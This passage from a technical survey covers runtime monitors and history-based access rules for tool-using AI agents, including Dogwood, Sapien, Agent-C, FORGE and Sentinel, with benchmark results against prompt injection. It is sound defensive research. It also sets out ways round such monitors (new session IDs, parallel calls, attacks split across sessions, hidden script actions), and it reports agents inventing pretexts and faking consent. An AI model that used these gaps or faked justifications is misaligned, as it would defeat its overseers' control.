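It is also enough for an older rule called the low-water-mark policy, which protects trustworthy data from contamination. Every file and program has an integrity level. Reading a less trustworthy file lowers the program's level to match, and a program can't write to anything above its level. Under this policy, an assistant that had read a stranger's web page could no longer change the firm's supplier records. The monitor can work out the assistant's level from an unordered list of what the assistant has read.

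Other rules depend on order. Suppose the firm allows a payment only if someone has checked the bank details since the last edit:

| Order of events | Decision on the payment |
|---|---|
| Edit, check, pay | Allow |
| Check, edit, pay | Refuse |

Before the payment, both sequences contain the same two events, so a monitor that stores only the set of events must make the same decision in both cases. Fong proves that such a monitor cannot enforce some rules, using an artificial rule that forbids some orderings of four events. He also considers monitors that can erase events from the set. In the payment example, the monitor could decide both cases correctly by erasing "check" whenever someone edits the details. Erasing makes more rules enforceable, but Fong proves that some still require a fuller record.

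These results depend on what counts as an event. A monitor that stores only the set of past events can't enforce a limit of three payments a day if every payment is recorded as the same event, because repeating an event doesn't change the set. If each event includes its position in the sequence, the set contains the full history, and the monitor can enforce any policy that it could enforce with a complete log.

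Fong describes each kind of partial record as a function $\alpha$ that turns a trace into a summary. For any traces $w$ and $w'$ and any new event $a$, it must satisfy

$$\alpha(w) = \alpha(w') \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(wa) = \alpha(w'a).$$

This ensures that the monitor can update its summary from each new event without going back to the full trace, but not that the summary is adequate for enforcing a particular rule. For example, a list of the last 20 calls satisfies the condition but can't enforce the ban on email after a confidential read. After 20 more harmless calls, the list is the same as if the assistant had never opened the file. Agents can easily make that many calls in one task, and an injected instruction could tell them to.

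### Comparing values across events

A payment rule also has to match each payment with its own approval. First-order temporal logic can express this by combining variables, which stand for data such as account numbers, with operators for the order of events. This is more convenient than running a separate automaton for every payment, because the firm doesn't know in advance how many payments there will be.

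*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version of this logic for agents. Its example is a rule that an irreversible action on an object requires an earlier approval for that same object. In symbols,

$$\forall o : \; \square\,\bigl(\mathrm{irreversible}(o) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \mathrm{approved}(o)\bigr),$$

where $\square$ means "at every point in the trace" and $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point". If Carla approves the deletion of one report, the assistant can't use that approval to delete another.

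For a payment $p$ to account $y$ of amount $m$, the firm could require

$$\mathrm{release}(p,y,m) \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{\leq 24\text{h}}\, \mathrm{approved}(p,y,m) \;\wedge\; \neg \blacklozenge\, \exists y', m' : \mathrm{release}(p,y',m').$$

Suppose Carla approves £9,400 for the supplier's usual account, and the assistant then changes the account number. The release no longer matches any approval, so the monitor blocks it. The time limit makes old approvals expire. The last condition stops the assistant from paying the same bill twice. The first condition alone would allow this, because an approval stays in the trace after it is used.

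MonPoly, an existing tool, can check traces against rules of this type. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks whether the trace would still comply with the proposed call added. Both depend on the quality of the trace. If the trace records that Carla approved payment 17 but omits the account number, the monitor can't detect a change to that number. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats trustworthy information about where data came from as a prerequisite for history rules.

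### History rules and information-flow control

The email automaton checks only whether the assistant has read a confidential file, not what its email contains. Information-flow control instead labels data and tracks the labels as programs copy or combine the data. Harvan and Pretschner point out in *State-based Usage Control Enforcement with Data Flow Tracking using System Call Interposition* that a limit on spreading data usually applies to every copy, not just to one file. They therefore added data-flow tracking to a monitor that checks programs' requests to the operating system.

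Suppose the accounting firm's assistant reads Northbank's forecasts and the public tax calendar in one session, then prepares three emails. Whether the monitor allows each email depends on the method it uses and on whether ordinary software or a language model handled the data.

| Email | Email automaton | Flow labels, ordinary software | Flow labels, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax deadline, to Miller's | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
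| Summary of Northbank's forecasts, to Northbank | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Northbank's expected losses, to Southbank | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The automaton blocks all three emails, although only the last would reveal a secret to a competitor. If ordinary software copies the deadline from the calendar into a template, flow control can show that the message contains nothing from Northbank. Flow control allows the second email because Northbank may see its own data.

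If a language model writes the deadline email, the only safe label for the email is one that combines the labels of everything in the model's context, as with notes an agent saves to memory. The email to Miller's then has Northbank's label, and the monitor blocks it.

When all the data passes through one context, careful flow control and a detailed history rule make much the same decisions. Flow control still allows the summary for Northbank, but a history rule could too if the monitor recorded whose files the assistant had read and compared those owners with the recipient.

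To get the advantage back, the firm has to keep some data away from the model that has read the secret. The assistant could ask ordinary software to send Miller's the deadline, and the software could fill in the date itself. But the assistant's decision to send the message might still depend on the forecasts. If it sent reminders only when Northbank expected heavy losses, anyone who knew this could learn about the losses from a message that contained only a date. Strict flow control would label the decision as well and block the message. Abadi and Fournet considered flow control often too restrictive and impractical for general-purpose software, even when no language model was involved.

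The methods also fail in different ways when the surrounding software has errors. Suppose a document tool summarises Northbank's forecasts but returns the summary without a label. Flow control would let the assistant email the summary to Southbank, while the automaton would still block the email if the monitor had recorded the confidential read. Suppose instead that Northbank sends its forecasts in the body of an email. The automaton stays in CLEAR if the firm has classified only files as confidential, but flow control can protect the forecasts if the mail system labels messages by sender.

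A history rule therefore depends on a complete list of the ways confidential data can reach the agent and the ways it can leave. Flow control needs the same coverage, plus correct labels on the data and a correct rule for how each tool and model passes those labels on. If the accounting firm uses a separate agent instance for each client, a simple history rule can limit each instance's email to that client and the tax office. The rule would cause few false denials, because an instance working for one client rarely needs to email another client.

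## History rules on tool calls: languages, products and test results

Companies can already buy a monitor that applies history rules to tool calls. AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents, can send each call through a gateway that checks it against the customer's policies. Standard policies are stateless, but customers can also write what Amazon calls temporal policies, which depend on earlier calls in the same session. These are written in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar, Amazon's language for ordinary access rules. The gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

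### What a Dogwood rule can express

A Dogwood rule can refer to three kinds of recorded event:

| Event | When AgentCore records it | Data it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The gateway allows a call | The call's inputs |
| Response | The tool returns successfully | Inputs and outputs |
| Error | The gateway refuses the call, or the tool fails | The call's inputs |

A request event shows only that the gateway let a call through. A rule that depends on a completed step, such as an identity check, should therefore look for a response.

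Rules search these events with a few operators. "Formerly within" is true if a matching event happened within a given time, such as the past hour. "Since within" is true if one event happened within that time and some condition has held ever since. Rules can also count matching events or sum a value across them, such as transfer amounts.

In one example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account that it looked up earlier in the session. In simplified form, the rule is:

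```
permit transfer_funds when
    formerly within 1h:
        a get_account_balance response
        with accountId = this transfer's toAccount
```

It leads to these decisions:

| Calls in one session | Decision on the transfer |
|---|---|
| Transfer to account A | Refuse |
| Look up account A, then transfer to A | Allow |
| Look up account A, then transfer to account B | Refuse |

A second rule has to permit the lookup. Without that rule, the gateway would refuse the lookup and record an error, and no transfer could go ahead.

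The rule stops an agent from paying an account number that it invented or copied from a fraudulent invoice, as long as the lookup tool returns only genuine customers' accounts. It doesn't check that the money is going to the right customer, so an attacker who is also a customer could inject an instruction to look up the attacker's account and then pay it.

The one-time approval uses "since within". AWS's version allows a transfer only if an approval finished within the past hour and no transfer has finished since:

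$$\exists\, t \geq \text{now} - 1\text{h} : \; \mathrm{approved}(t) \;\wedge\; \forall\, t' > t : \neg\,\mathrm{transferred}(t')$$

The first transfer uses up the approval, so the gateway refuses a second transfer until another approval arrives. AWS's example uses an account lookup in place of a real approval, and the agent can make that lookup itself. A real firm would need an approval tool that only a manager can use.

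The example also doesn't connect an approval with a particular payment. Suppose Carla approves payments 1 and 2 together. Once the assistant has released payment 1, a transfer has finished since both approvals, so the gateway refuses payment 2. The firm could avoid this false denial by matching the payment number in both halves of the rule, and it should match the payee and amount too. Similarly, in another AWS example, an agent may sell shares only after an approval for the same stock and number of shares.

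Some history rules set limits using counts or sums. One AWS rule allows three transfers in any five minutes. Another blocks any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000, so an agent that has sent 1,000 twice in that time can't send another 1,000. AWS warns that a count covers events, not people. If a rule requires two approvals, one manager could give both.

### What fits in a session

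A temporal policy can use the history of only one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. A caller who chooses a new ID gets an empty history, so AWS says a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller.

When the history is missing, some rules block calls and others let them through. A new session has no record of earlier calls, so the gateway refuses a transfer that requires a prior lookup but allows a fourth transfer even if a rule forbids it. Firms should therefore write history rules as permissions that require evidence of past actions wherever they can. A ban based on past actions is reliable only if trusted software, rather than the agent, assigns the session ID.

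AWS also limits each time window to 24 hours, each policy to three temporal operators, and each policy engine to 25 temporal policies. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends all of the engine's open sessions, because their history no longer matches the rules in force. The next call in one of those sessions fails, and the agent has to start a new session with no history.

Temporal policies suit short tasks with a fixed order of steps. The accounting firm could use them to require a supplier lookup before a payment, a recent approval before the payment's release, or a successful security check before an upload. Limits on the number or total value of payments can also restrain an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't try to evade the rules.

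Dogwood can't enforce a lasting Chinese Wall because its rules can't look back more than a day. An accountant who read Northbank's forecasts in March should still be unable to read those of its competitor, Southbank, in June. Even within a day, the history would be lost if the accountant started a new session or an administrator changed a policy. Because the wall is a ban that depends on this history, each loss would reopen the competitor's files. Separation of duty has the same problem, since its record also has to outlast the session.

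The firm should keep these long-term facts, such as which clients an accountant has worked for or who drafted a payment, in its own database. Trusted software could then pass them to the gateway as ordinary attributes of the request, and a stateless rule would be enough to enforce the wall.

### Sapien: a new policy for every request

Developers write Dogwood rules in advance, and the same rules apply to every task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gets a new policy for each request. A language model writes the policy from the user's message and the tools' documentation before the agent starts work. As with Zhu and Wang's intent certificates, text in emails, web pages or tool results can't influence this first policy.

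The policy is a regular expression, which is a compact description of the permitted sequences of calls. A dot means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", an asterisk means "any number of times", and two vertical bars let the steps of two jobs mix in any order. Suppose Ana asks the accounting firm's assistant to draft a payment for Miller's latest invoice from Hill Mills, a flour supplier. The policy might be:

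```
list_invoices@inv . draft_payment(payee="Hill Mills",
                                  amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The label `@inv` stores the result of the first call. `on_invoice` is a short program, also written by the model, that compares the proposed amount with that result. The monitor refuses a payment if the assistant hasn't read the invoices, names another payee, or makes up an amount. It also refuses a second payment, because the expression contains only one payment.

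Sometimes a call could belong to more than one part of the policy. Suppose an agent has to forward an invoice and answer a message from Bob, and it starts both jobs by searching the inbox. After two searches, the monitor keeps both ways of matching searches to jobs. When the agent forwards an email, the monitor drops the one that doesn't fit.

For some requests, such as "do the tasks on my list at this web address", the steps aren't known in advance. Sapien's first policy allows the agent only to fetch the page, and leaves a hole for the rest. After the agent fetches the page, the model fills the hole with a policy for the tasks listed there. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence that part of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user asked for whatever tasks are on the page, and because the alternative is to allow every tool after the page loads.

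The monitor can use a language model to check yes-or-no conditions that ordinary code can't, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker may fool that model, but the fixed limits on recipients and the number of emails still apply.

Sapien's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the agent completely. It treats the user's message, the model that writes the policy, the tools' documentation and the software that intercepts calls as trusted. The researchers tested the policies more strictly than most studies do, by looking for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal rather than counting how often an agent obeyed injected instructions. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every yes-or-no check, and that a hole filled from the attacker's text would allow every call.

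The tests used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks in 32 applications such as GitHub and Google Workspace. For comparison, a model also wrote a simple list of permitted tools for each request.

| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a list of tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |
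| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% |

Toolathlon's tasks are harder to protect because the researchers designed the attacks to misuse tools that the tasks need. In one attack, the agent has to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text, usually text the agent itself would write.

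The policies had little effect on task completion. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. In the 20-task Toolathlon sample, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. Some policies were too literal. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's message, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

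Sapien's main drawback is that it slows agents down. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without, and writing the policy alone took 148 seconds. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the average rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144, depending on the model. Checks that don't need a language model took less than a millisecond.

Sapien is therefore a good defence for long tasks in which an attacker might redirect the agent. Like a certificate, it doesn't protect the firm's clients from Ana's own requests. Each policy also covers only one task, so Sapien can't maintain a Chinese Wall between tasks.

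### Agent-C: checking a call as the model generates it

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks its rules while the model generates a call. Developers write rules about the order of calls, and these rules can also query the company's current records. In the paper's shop example, the agent may open an order only if an earlier call identified the customer and the shop's records list that customer as the order's owner. Another rule checks the records to ensure that a refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card.

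Agent-C gives the trace so far, $\tau$, and the rules, $\Psi$, to an automated solver, which looks for a way to continue without breaking a rule. The trace complies if

$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!] \ \text{is satisfiable}.$$

An agent may open a file that it must close later, because it can still comply. When the agent tries to finish, the solver checks whether the trace can end there.

A language model writes a call in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one from a list of probabilities. If a company runs the model itself, Agent-C can use those probabilities. It checks the type of each argument as the model writes it and, if the type is wrong, erases only that argument. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it against the rules. If the call breaks one, Agent-C goes back and generates another, with a penalty that discourages the same violation. Commercial providers don't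 give customers all the token probabilities, so when a call from one of their models fails a check, Agent-C has to discard the whole call and prompt the model again.

The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent for help with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 attacks to each setting, where a customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order. The tests cover careless agents and dishonest customers, but not instructions hidden in documents. Each cell in the table below gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

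| Setting and model | Ordinary tasks without a violation | Ordinary tasks completed without a violation | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% | 29% → 0% |
| Shop, Qwen3-32B | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% | 14% → 0% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% | 12% → 0% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35% → 100% | 17% → 36% | 6% → 0% |

Agent-C achieves perfect compliance by design because it discards every call that breaks a written rule, but the rules may not capture everything the shop or airline intended. The completion figures count only tasks the agent finished without a violation, so some of the improvement may come from tasks it had previously completed by breaking a rule. AgentSpec, a simpler monitor, scored slightly higher on this measure in the airline tests with Qwen3-32B, at 39%, but it allowed violations in about a fifth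 of tasks.

Agent-C raised the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. The agent records the customer's confirmation in the trace by calling a tool, so a hijacked agent could record a confirmation that the customer never gave. C-Trace avoids this problem by accepting consent only from the company's own consent mechanism.

### Checking what influenced a call

When several agents work at once, an event in the log may not have influenced the events that follow it. Suppose one assistant reads Northbank's forecasts, and a minute later another assistant, which has received nothing from the first, emails Miller's. A rule based only on the order of events might block the email. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead records a graph of which messages and results could have influenced each event. It blocks the email only if the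 graph has a path from the forecasts to the email.

FORGE's threat model assumes attackers can control agents and the documents they read, but not the monitor or the software that records events. FORGE compares two policies on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. One blocks important actions whenever untrusted text could have influenced them. The other checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, so it can allow some actions after the agent has read untrusted text. In all three rows, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

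| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 84% | 5.9 seconds |
| Block actions after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33% | 10.2 seconds |
| Check the request and the target's source | 0.9% | 63% | 7.7 seconds |

The second policy is the better compromise, since it prevents almost as many attacks and allows nearly twice as much work. Under it, the agent still completes about a quarter fewer tasks than it does without FORGE. In separate customer-service tests, the median policy decision took less than a millisecond.

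*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses a similar graph. Administrators label each agent, tool and database with security attributes, and set rules for which paths through the graph the monitor should allow, block or refer to the user. The paper considers attackers who can write the user's message, tamper with tool results or stored documents, or supply one of the agents. No attack succeeded against SEAgent on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, and took about as long. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, so the results provide little evidence about agents that stray on their own.

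*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the instructions that come with "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that users add to an agent. A language model translates the instructions into formal rules, and a solver checks the trace against them. This is meant to catch malicious skills or documents that lead the agent to break those instructions. In 152 recorded runs, VIGIL detected 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 that didn't. AgentSpec and Progent, two monitors that judge each call as the agent proposes it, detected 34 and 40 of the 72, respectively. Progent also wrongly flagged 47 runs that broke no rule.

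VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average, but translating the instructions took 4.1 of those seconds, and a company could save and reuse the translation. Because the runs had already finished, the study couldn't measure whether agents would still complete their tasks when VIGIL blocked a call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* has the same limitation, since it also replays recorded behaviour.

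### Refusing, explaining and steering

Refusing a tool call prevents the violation but may leave the agent stuck. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found that agents can keep repeating a blocked call if nobody tells them what to do instead. In their example, a company's travel rules require an agent to check the distance before it books a flight. Their monitor refuses an early booking and tells the agent to check the distance first. It also warns the agent away from steps that are harmless in themselves but would make it impossible to finish the task within the rules.

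Telling an agent why a call was blocked works well when there is another way to do the task. FORGE gives agents these explanations. On τ²-Bench, a newer version of τ-bench, agents' success rate in tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call was 31 percentage points higher than without FORGE in the airline setting and 8 points higher in the shop setting. With Sapien on Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry.

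On AgentDojo, however, the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of Sapien's 54 refusals. In most of these refusals, the policy wrongly blocked the task's main action, such as sending the email the user had asked for. No other action could replace it, so explaining the refusal couldn't help.

Steering the model as it generates a call can save some of this effort. The Agent-C paper compares its two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Both prevented every violation, but going back within a call worked better than prompting the model again. The agent completed 42% of shop tasks instead of 37% and 39% of airline tasks instead of 37%, and it used 24% to 40% fewer input tokens. These gains are modest, and they require access to the model's token probabilities.

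An agent may also learn from an explanation what to fake. In Anand and colleagues' tests, agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class. If the accounting firm's monitor reports that a payment needs a manager's approval, the assistant mustn't be able to supply that approval itself. The monitor can safely instruct the assistant to look up a supplier, because the lookup produces its own evidence, but it should send a request for approval directly to Carla.

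Firms also have to decide whether a refusal is a sign of an attack. One of AWS's example rules blocks transfers for three minutes after the gateway refuses an account lookup. This could slow a hijacked agent, but it would also block an uncompromised agent that has just corrected its mistake.

Anand and colleagues' monitor enforces duties by stopping the agent from declaring a task finished while a required step is missing. The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) keeps an unfinished duty open. If the session ends before the duty is fulfilled, the monitor reports a failure, but by then it can only alert someone.

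### Actions that the monitor never sees

A history rule can't use an event that is missing from the trace. In one of VIGIL's errors, an agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The rules required a check between those two steps, but the trace recorded only that the agent had run a script, so VIGIL didn't detect the violation. FORGE can't control a program that opens its own network connection outside the software FORGE watches.

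The agent's final answer can also go unchecked. FORGE didn't check it in its AgentDojo tests, and the attacks that still had an effect did so through that answer. Sapien doesn't check it either, because it isn't a tool call.

Narrow tools are easier to monitor. A monitor can easily check the payee and amount in a payment call, but it can't reliably work out what an arbitrary program will do. In the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues disabled the tool that runs Python code and required Sapien's policies to restrict terminal commands. A firm whose agents must run programs needs a sandbox as well as history rules.

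### Parallel calls

A rule that works when calls run in order can fail when they run at the same time. Suppose Carla gives the assistant one approval under AWS's one-time rule, and the assistant sends two transfer requests at once. The rule permits both because no transfer has finished since the approval. AWS advises developers to wait for each response before sending a request that depends on it, but a hijacked agent might not wait.

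Sapien would have the same weakness if the software around it let calls overlap, because it moves to the next step of the policy only after a call returns. FORGE delays each decision until its graph includes everything that led to the call, but it can still miss an influence if a single function runs several operations at once and uses a result before FORGE has recorded it.

For payments, the firm shouldn't rely on the monitor alone. The payment service could mark an approval as used in the same indivisible step that sends the money, so a second request fails however quickly it arrives.

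### Delegated agents

When one agent passes work to another, the monitor has to connect their histories without passing on permissions by accident. The FORGE paper tests this on a system in which five specialised agents study drug side effects. An agent needs approval before it requests drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration's database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and the system still reached the right conclusion every time. Each delegation started a new agent session that needed its own approval, which raised the average time from 59 to 67 seconds.

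SEAgent also tracks paths between agents, so its rules can stop an agent from getting a more powerful one to act for it. In AgentCore, the history stays with a request only if every component passes on an identity token. AWS's own components do this automatically, but a company has to add it to any of its own software that sits between them. Temporal policies also don't work across AWS accounts or regions. If the accounting firm gave each department its own account, an assistant in one could delegate work to an assistant in another, where the first assistant's history would have no effect.

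### Harm spread across sessions

An attacker can also split a harmful act across sessions that each obey the rules. Suppose the accounting firm limits total payments to £10,000 per session, and an attacker sends a false invoice for £9,400 on each of five days. If the assistant pays each invoice in a new session, the attacker receives £47,000 and no session exceeds the limit. The attacker could steal Northbank's forecasts in the same way, a few figures at a time.

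A rule can take account of payments from earlier sessions if it can query lasting records. Agent-C could check how much the firm has paid a supplier this month if the payment tool's developer provided a function that returns the total. With Dogwood, trusted software could add the total to each request as an attribute. The total has to come from the payment service's own ledger, which persists across sessions.

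None of the benchmark results above show how well these monitors handle this kind of attack. AgentDojo, Toolathlon and τ-bench test single tasks or conversations, so an attacker in those tests can't wait until a later session to act.

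## Writing the policies and keeping them correct

A monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written, using facts that someone has recorded. Writing the rules and recording the facts is probably the largest burden of purpose-based and history-based access control. The computing burden is small by comparison, since most of these checks take less than a millisecond.

### What the accounting firm must supply

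Suppose the accounting firm has 40 clients and its assistant has the original four tools. The firm recognises four purposes (tax work, payments, advice and marketing) and six categories of data, such as payroll and bank details. It keeps each category in its own subfolder, so documents inherit their labels. Its history rules use four types of event: a confidential read, an outgoing message, a draft or edit, and an approval.

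| Entries to write and maintain | 40 clients, 4 tools | 400 clients, 4 tools | 40 clients, 49 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of purposes and data categories | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Purpose of each tool | 4 | 4 | 49 |
| Whether each purpose needs each data category | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Whether each tool can cause each type of event | 16 | 16 | 196 |
| Each client's conflict class, permitted recipients and marketing consent | 120 | 1,200 | 120 |
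| Total | 174 | 1,254 | 399 |

With $P$ purposes, $K$ data categories, $T$ tools, $E$ event types and $C$ clients, the total is

$$P + K + T + PK + TE + 3C.$$

Most of the growth comes from facts about clients and tools, not from new rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) collected 538 tools from 36 Model Context Protocol servers, or about 15 per server. At that rate, connecting three more servers would take the firm from four tools to about 49.

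The totals leave out exceptions, such as an outside auditor who may receive Northbank's accounts. They also apply only if competitors fall into neat classes. If the firm had to judge every pair of clients separately, 40 clients would require 780 decisions and 400 would require 79,800.

The entries also go out of date. Ana has worked for both Northbank and Miller's. If Southbank bought Miller's, she would be on both sides of the wall without having opened another file.

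### Rules written by hand

Temporal logic states history rules exactly, but people often make mistakes when they write or read it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students on a logic course and researchers who had seen temporal logic before. When they translated English sentences into formulas, two groups of students each got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. They made fewer mistakes reading formulas, with the two student groups misreading 23% and 24% and the researchers 15%.

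The most common writing mistake was to leave out an "always". The firm's ban on email after a confidential read is

$$\square\,(\mathrm{read} \rightarrow \square\,\neg\mathrm{email}),$$

where the inner $\square$ means "from this point on". Without the inner $\square$, the rule forbids an email only in the same step as the read. The monitor handles one call at a time, so the rule would never block anything. Without the outer $\square$, the rule applies only if the session's first call is a confidential read.

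People also misread "until". In standard temporal logic, "no payment until approval" requires an approval to happen eventually, so a session with no approval or payment would break the rule.

Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had confused earlier students, so error rates for ordinary rules are probably lower. Their formulas also described future events, while access rules mostly concern past ones. But an accounting firm's staff would usually have less training than either group. The staff can catch many mistakes by testing each rule on a few short traces, such as a confidential read followed by an email, before they use it.

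### Rules translated from plain language

A language model can translate a company's written policy into formal rules. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that does this in two steps. For each sentence, the model fills in a fixed form that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. Ordinary software then builds the formal policy from the forms. On 714 sentences from four public datasets, the result was faithful to the sentence 95.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% to 90.3% for other methods.

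Checks on a policy's structure miss most errors of meaning. For example, a rule that opens a patient's whole record can be well formed even if the sentence it was written from only lets staff see the patient's identifier. In the researchers' earlier work, structural tests caught only 9.2% of deliberately planted errors of this kind. The new system therefore also turns each rule back into English and uses a model to check whether the original sentence states it. This check sent 10.5% of sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. If the person corrected all 26, fewer than 1% of sentences would still have errors.

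That is good evidence for simple permissions, but weaker evidence for conditional ones. The policy language that Habib and colleagues used can't express a condition such as "after registration closes", so their software keeps it as an unenforced comment. A stricter version omits conditional permissions, which denies them altogether.

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) tested a model on a harder task, producing executable code. With a single prompt, the model's code passed every check for 15.3% of 372 policy statements. Dividing the work into steps and supplying a list of valid terms raised this to 50.3%. Some of the checks concerned coding style, so not every failure was a security hole. But with the single prompt, the model often dropped qualifiers such as "for their team", and it produced a working prohibition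 for only 37.5% of statements that denied access, compared with 87.5% with the longer method.

Rules about the order of events are harder to translate. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, nearly always wrote valid temporal logic but captured the intended meaning at most 78.6% of the time. On a different benchmark, the system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) wrote valid formulas 93.7% of the time and correct ones 27.8% of the time. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that success falls as formulas get larger and nest more time operators.

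Current models do well on most of the requirements in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), but their remaining errors would matter in an access policy. The models often reversed an "if-then". Given a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while others listen, they often formalised only half of it.

Letting a person resolve ambiguities seems to help a great deal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a translation tool that was right 86% of the time with such help and 44% without it.

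Models can also draft the table of tools and events. In Yan's tests on 100 unfamiliar tools, a model's labels matched people's labels exactly for 69% of the tools and agreed on the main action for 90%. The sample deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. A firm could use such a draft, but a person should check the labels for every tool that can send, pay or delete.

### Rules learned from observed runs

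*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from an agent's behavior, so nobody has to write them. The system records the agent during a trial period in which users make only legitimate requests. It builds a graph of the orders in which the agent used its tools, and groups similar inputs to derive text patterns and numerical limits. Afterwards, it allows a tool call only if the path to that tool is in the graph and the input fits a learned pattern.

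The researchers tested a research assistant and an IT support agent, learning from 60 runs of each. The system stopped 18 of 20 misuse attempts and wrongly blocked 8 of 80 legitimate requests. Another six legitimate requests failed because the agent's model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, so users would have seen 14 of the 80 fail. The attacks are too few, and some too crude, to show how the system would perform against a careful attacker. For example, one of the printed attacks uses a malformed email address.

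Learned patterns can be broader than they look. Patterns learned from only ten runs accepted almost any text. The paper's example policy supposedly limits file reading to two folders, but it ends with an alternative that matches any text file whose path contains no spaces. The same policy also forbids reading files after 8:25 pm, the latest time in the recorded runs. If an accounting firm learned its rules from runs in a quiet month, its assistant might be unable to read files late on the night before a tax deadline.

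More fundamentally, the rules describe what the agent did, not what it was entitled to do. If the firm's assistant used payroll files for pension offers during the trial, the learned policy would permit that use. The graph also records the order of tool calls but not whose files the assistant read, so it can't represent a Chinese Wall. Learning is useful for finding unusual behaviour and suggesting limits, but it can't determine which purposes are lawful or which clients compete.

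### When the deciding fact is missing

Even a correct rule fails if the system applying it lacks a fact it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* tests this with 120 office tasks, half of which break a company rule. In one, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file is restricted to HR and managers, but neither its innocuous name nor anything the tools return reveals this.

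The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and people reviewed every run. The models broke the rules in 90% to 98% of the risky tasks. The researchers had told the models to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised these figures. Adding the company's general rules to the instructions reduced violations to 41% overall, with rates from 25% to 85% depending on the model. A more careful model might ask more questions, but it cannot work out which file is restricted by reasoning alone.

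A filter that looked for sensitive words and figures caught only 40% of violations. The researchers' monitor, Sentinel, had access to the hidden facts about 30 contacts and 40 documents. Sentinel applies each action to a copy of those records before the action runs, and checks the result against seven rules. It caught 88% of violations and raised five false alarms in 599 runs.

Sentinel's advantage depends on complete records. In a separate test, the researchers removed contacts and documents at random. Detection fell from 100% to 87% on average with a tenth of these records missing, and to 52% with half missing. False alarms stayed at zero, so users would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

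The accounting firm would have the same problem if it signed a new bank as a client and forgot to enter its conflict class. The monitor would find no conflict and allow the read. It should instead treat a missing class as unknown and refuse access until someone fills it in. Every late entry then causes a false denial, but the firm learns about the gap. Wrong labels can also cause both improper access and false denials, as C-Trace's tests with hidden and false data categories showed.

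### How working systems enforce their rules

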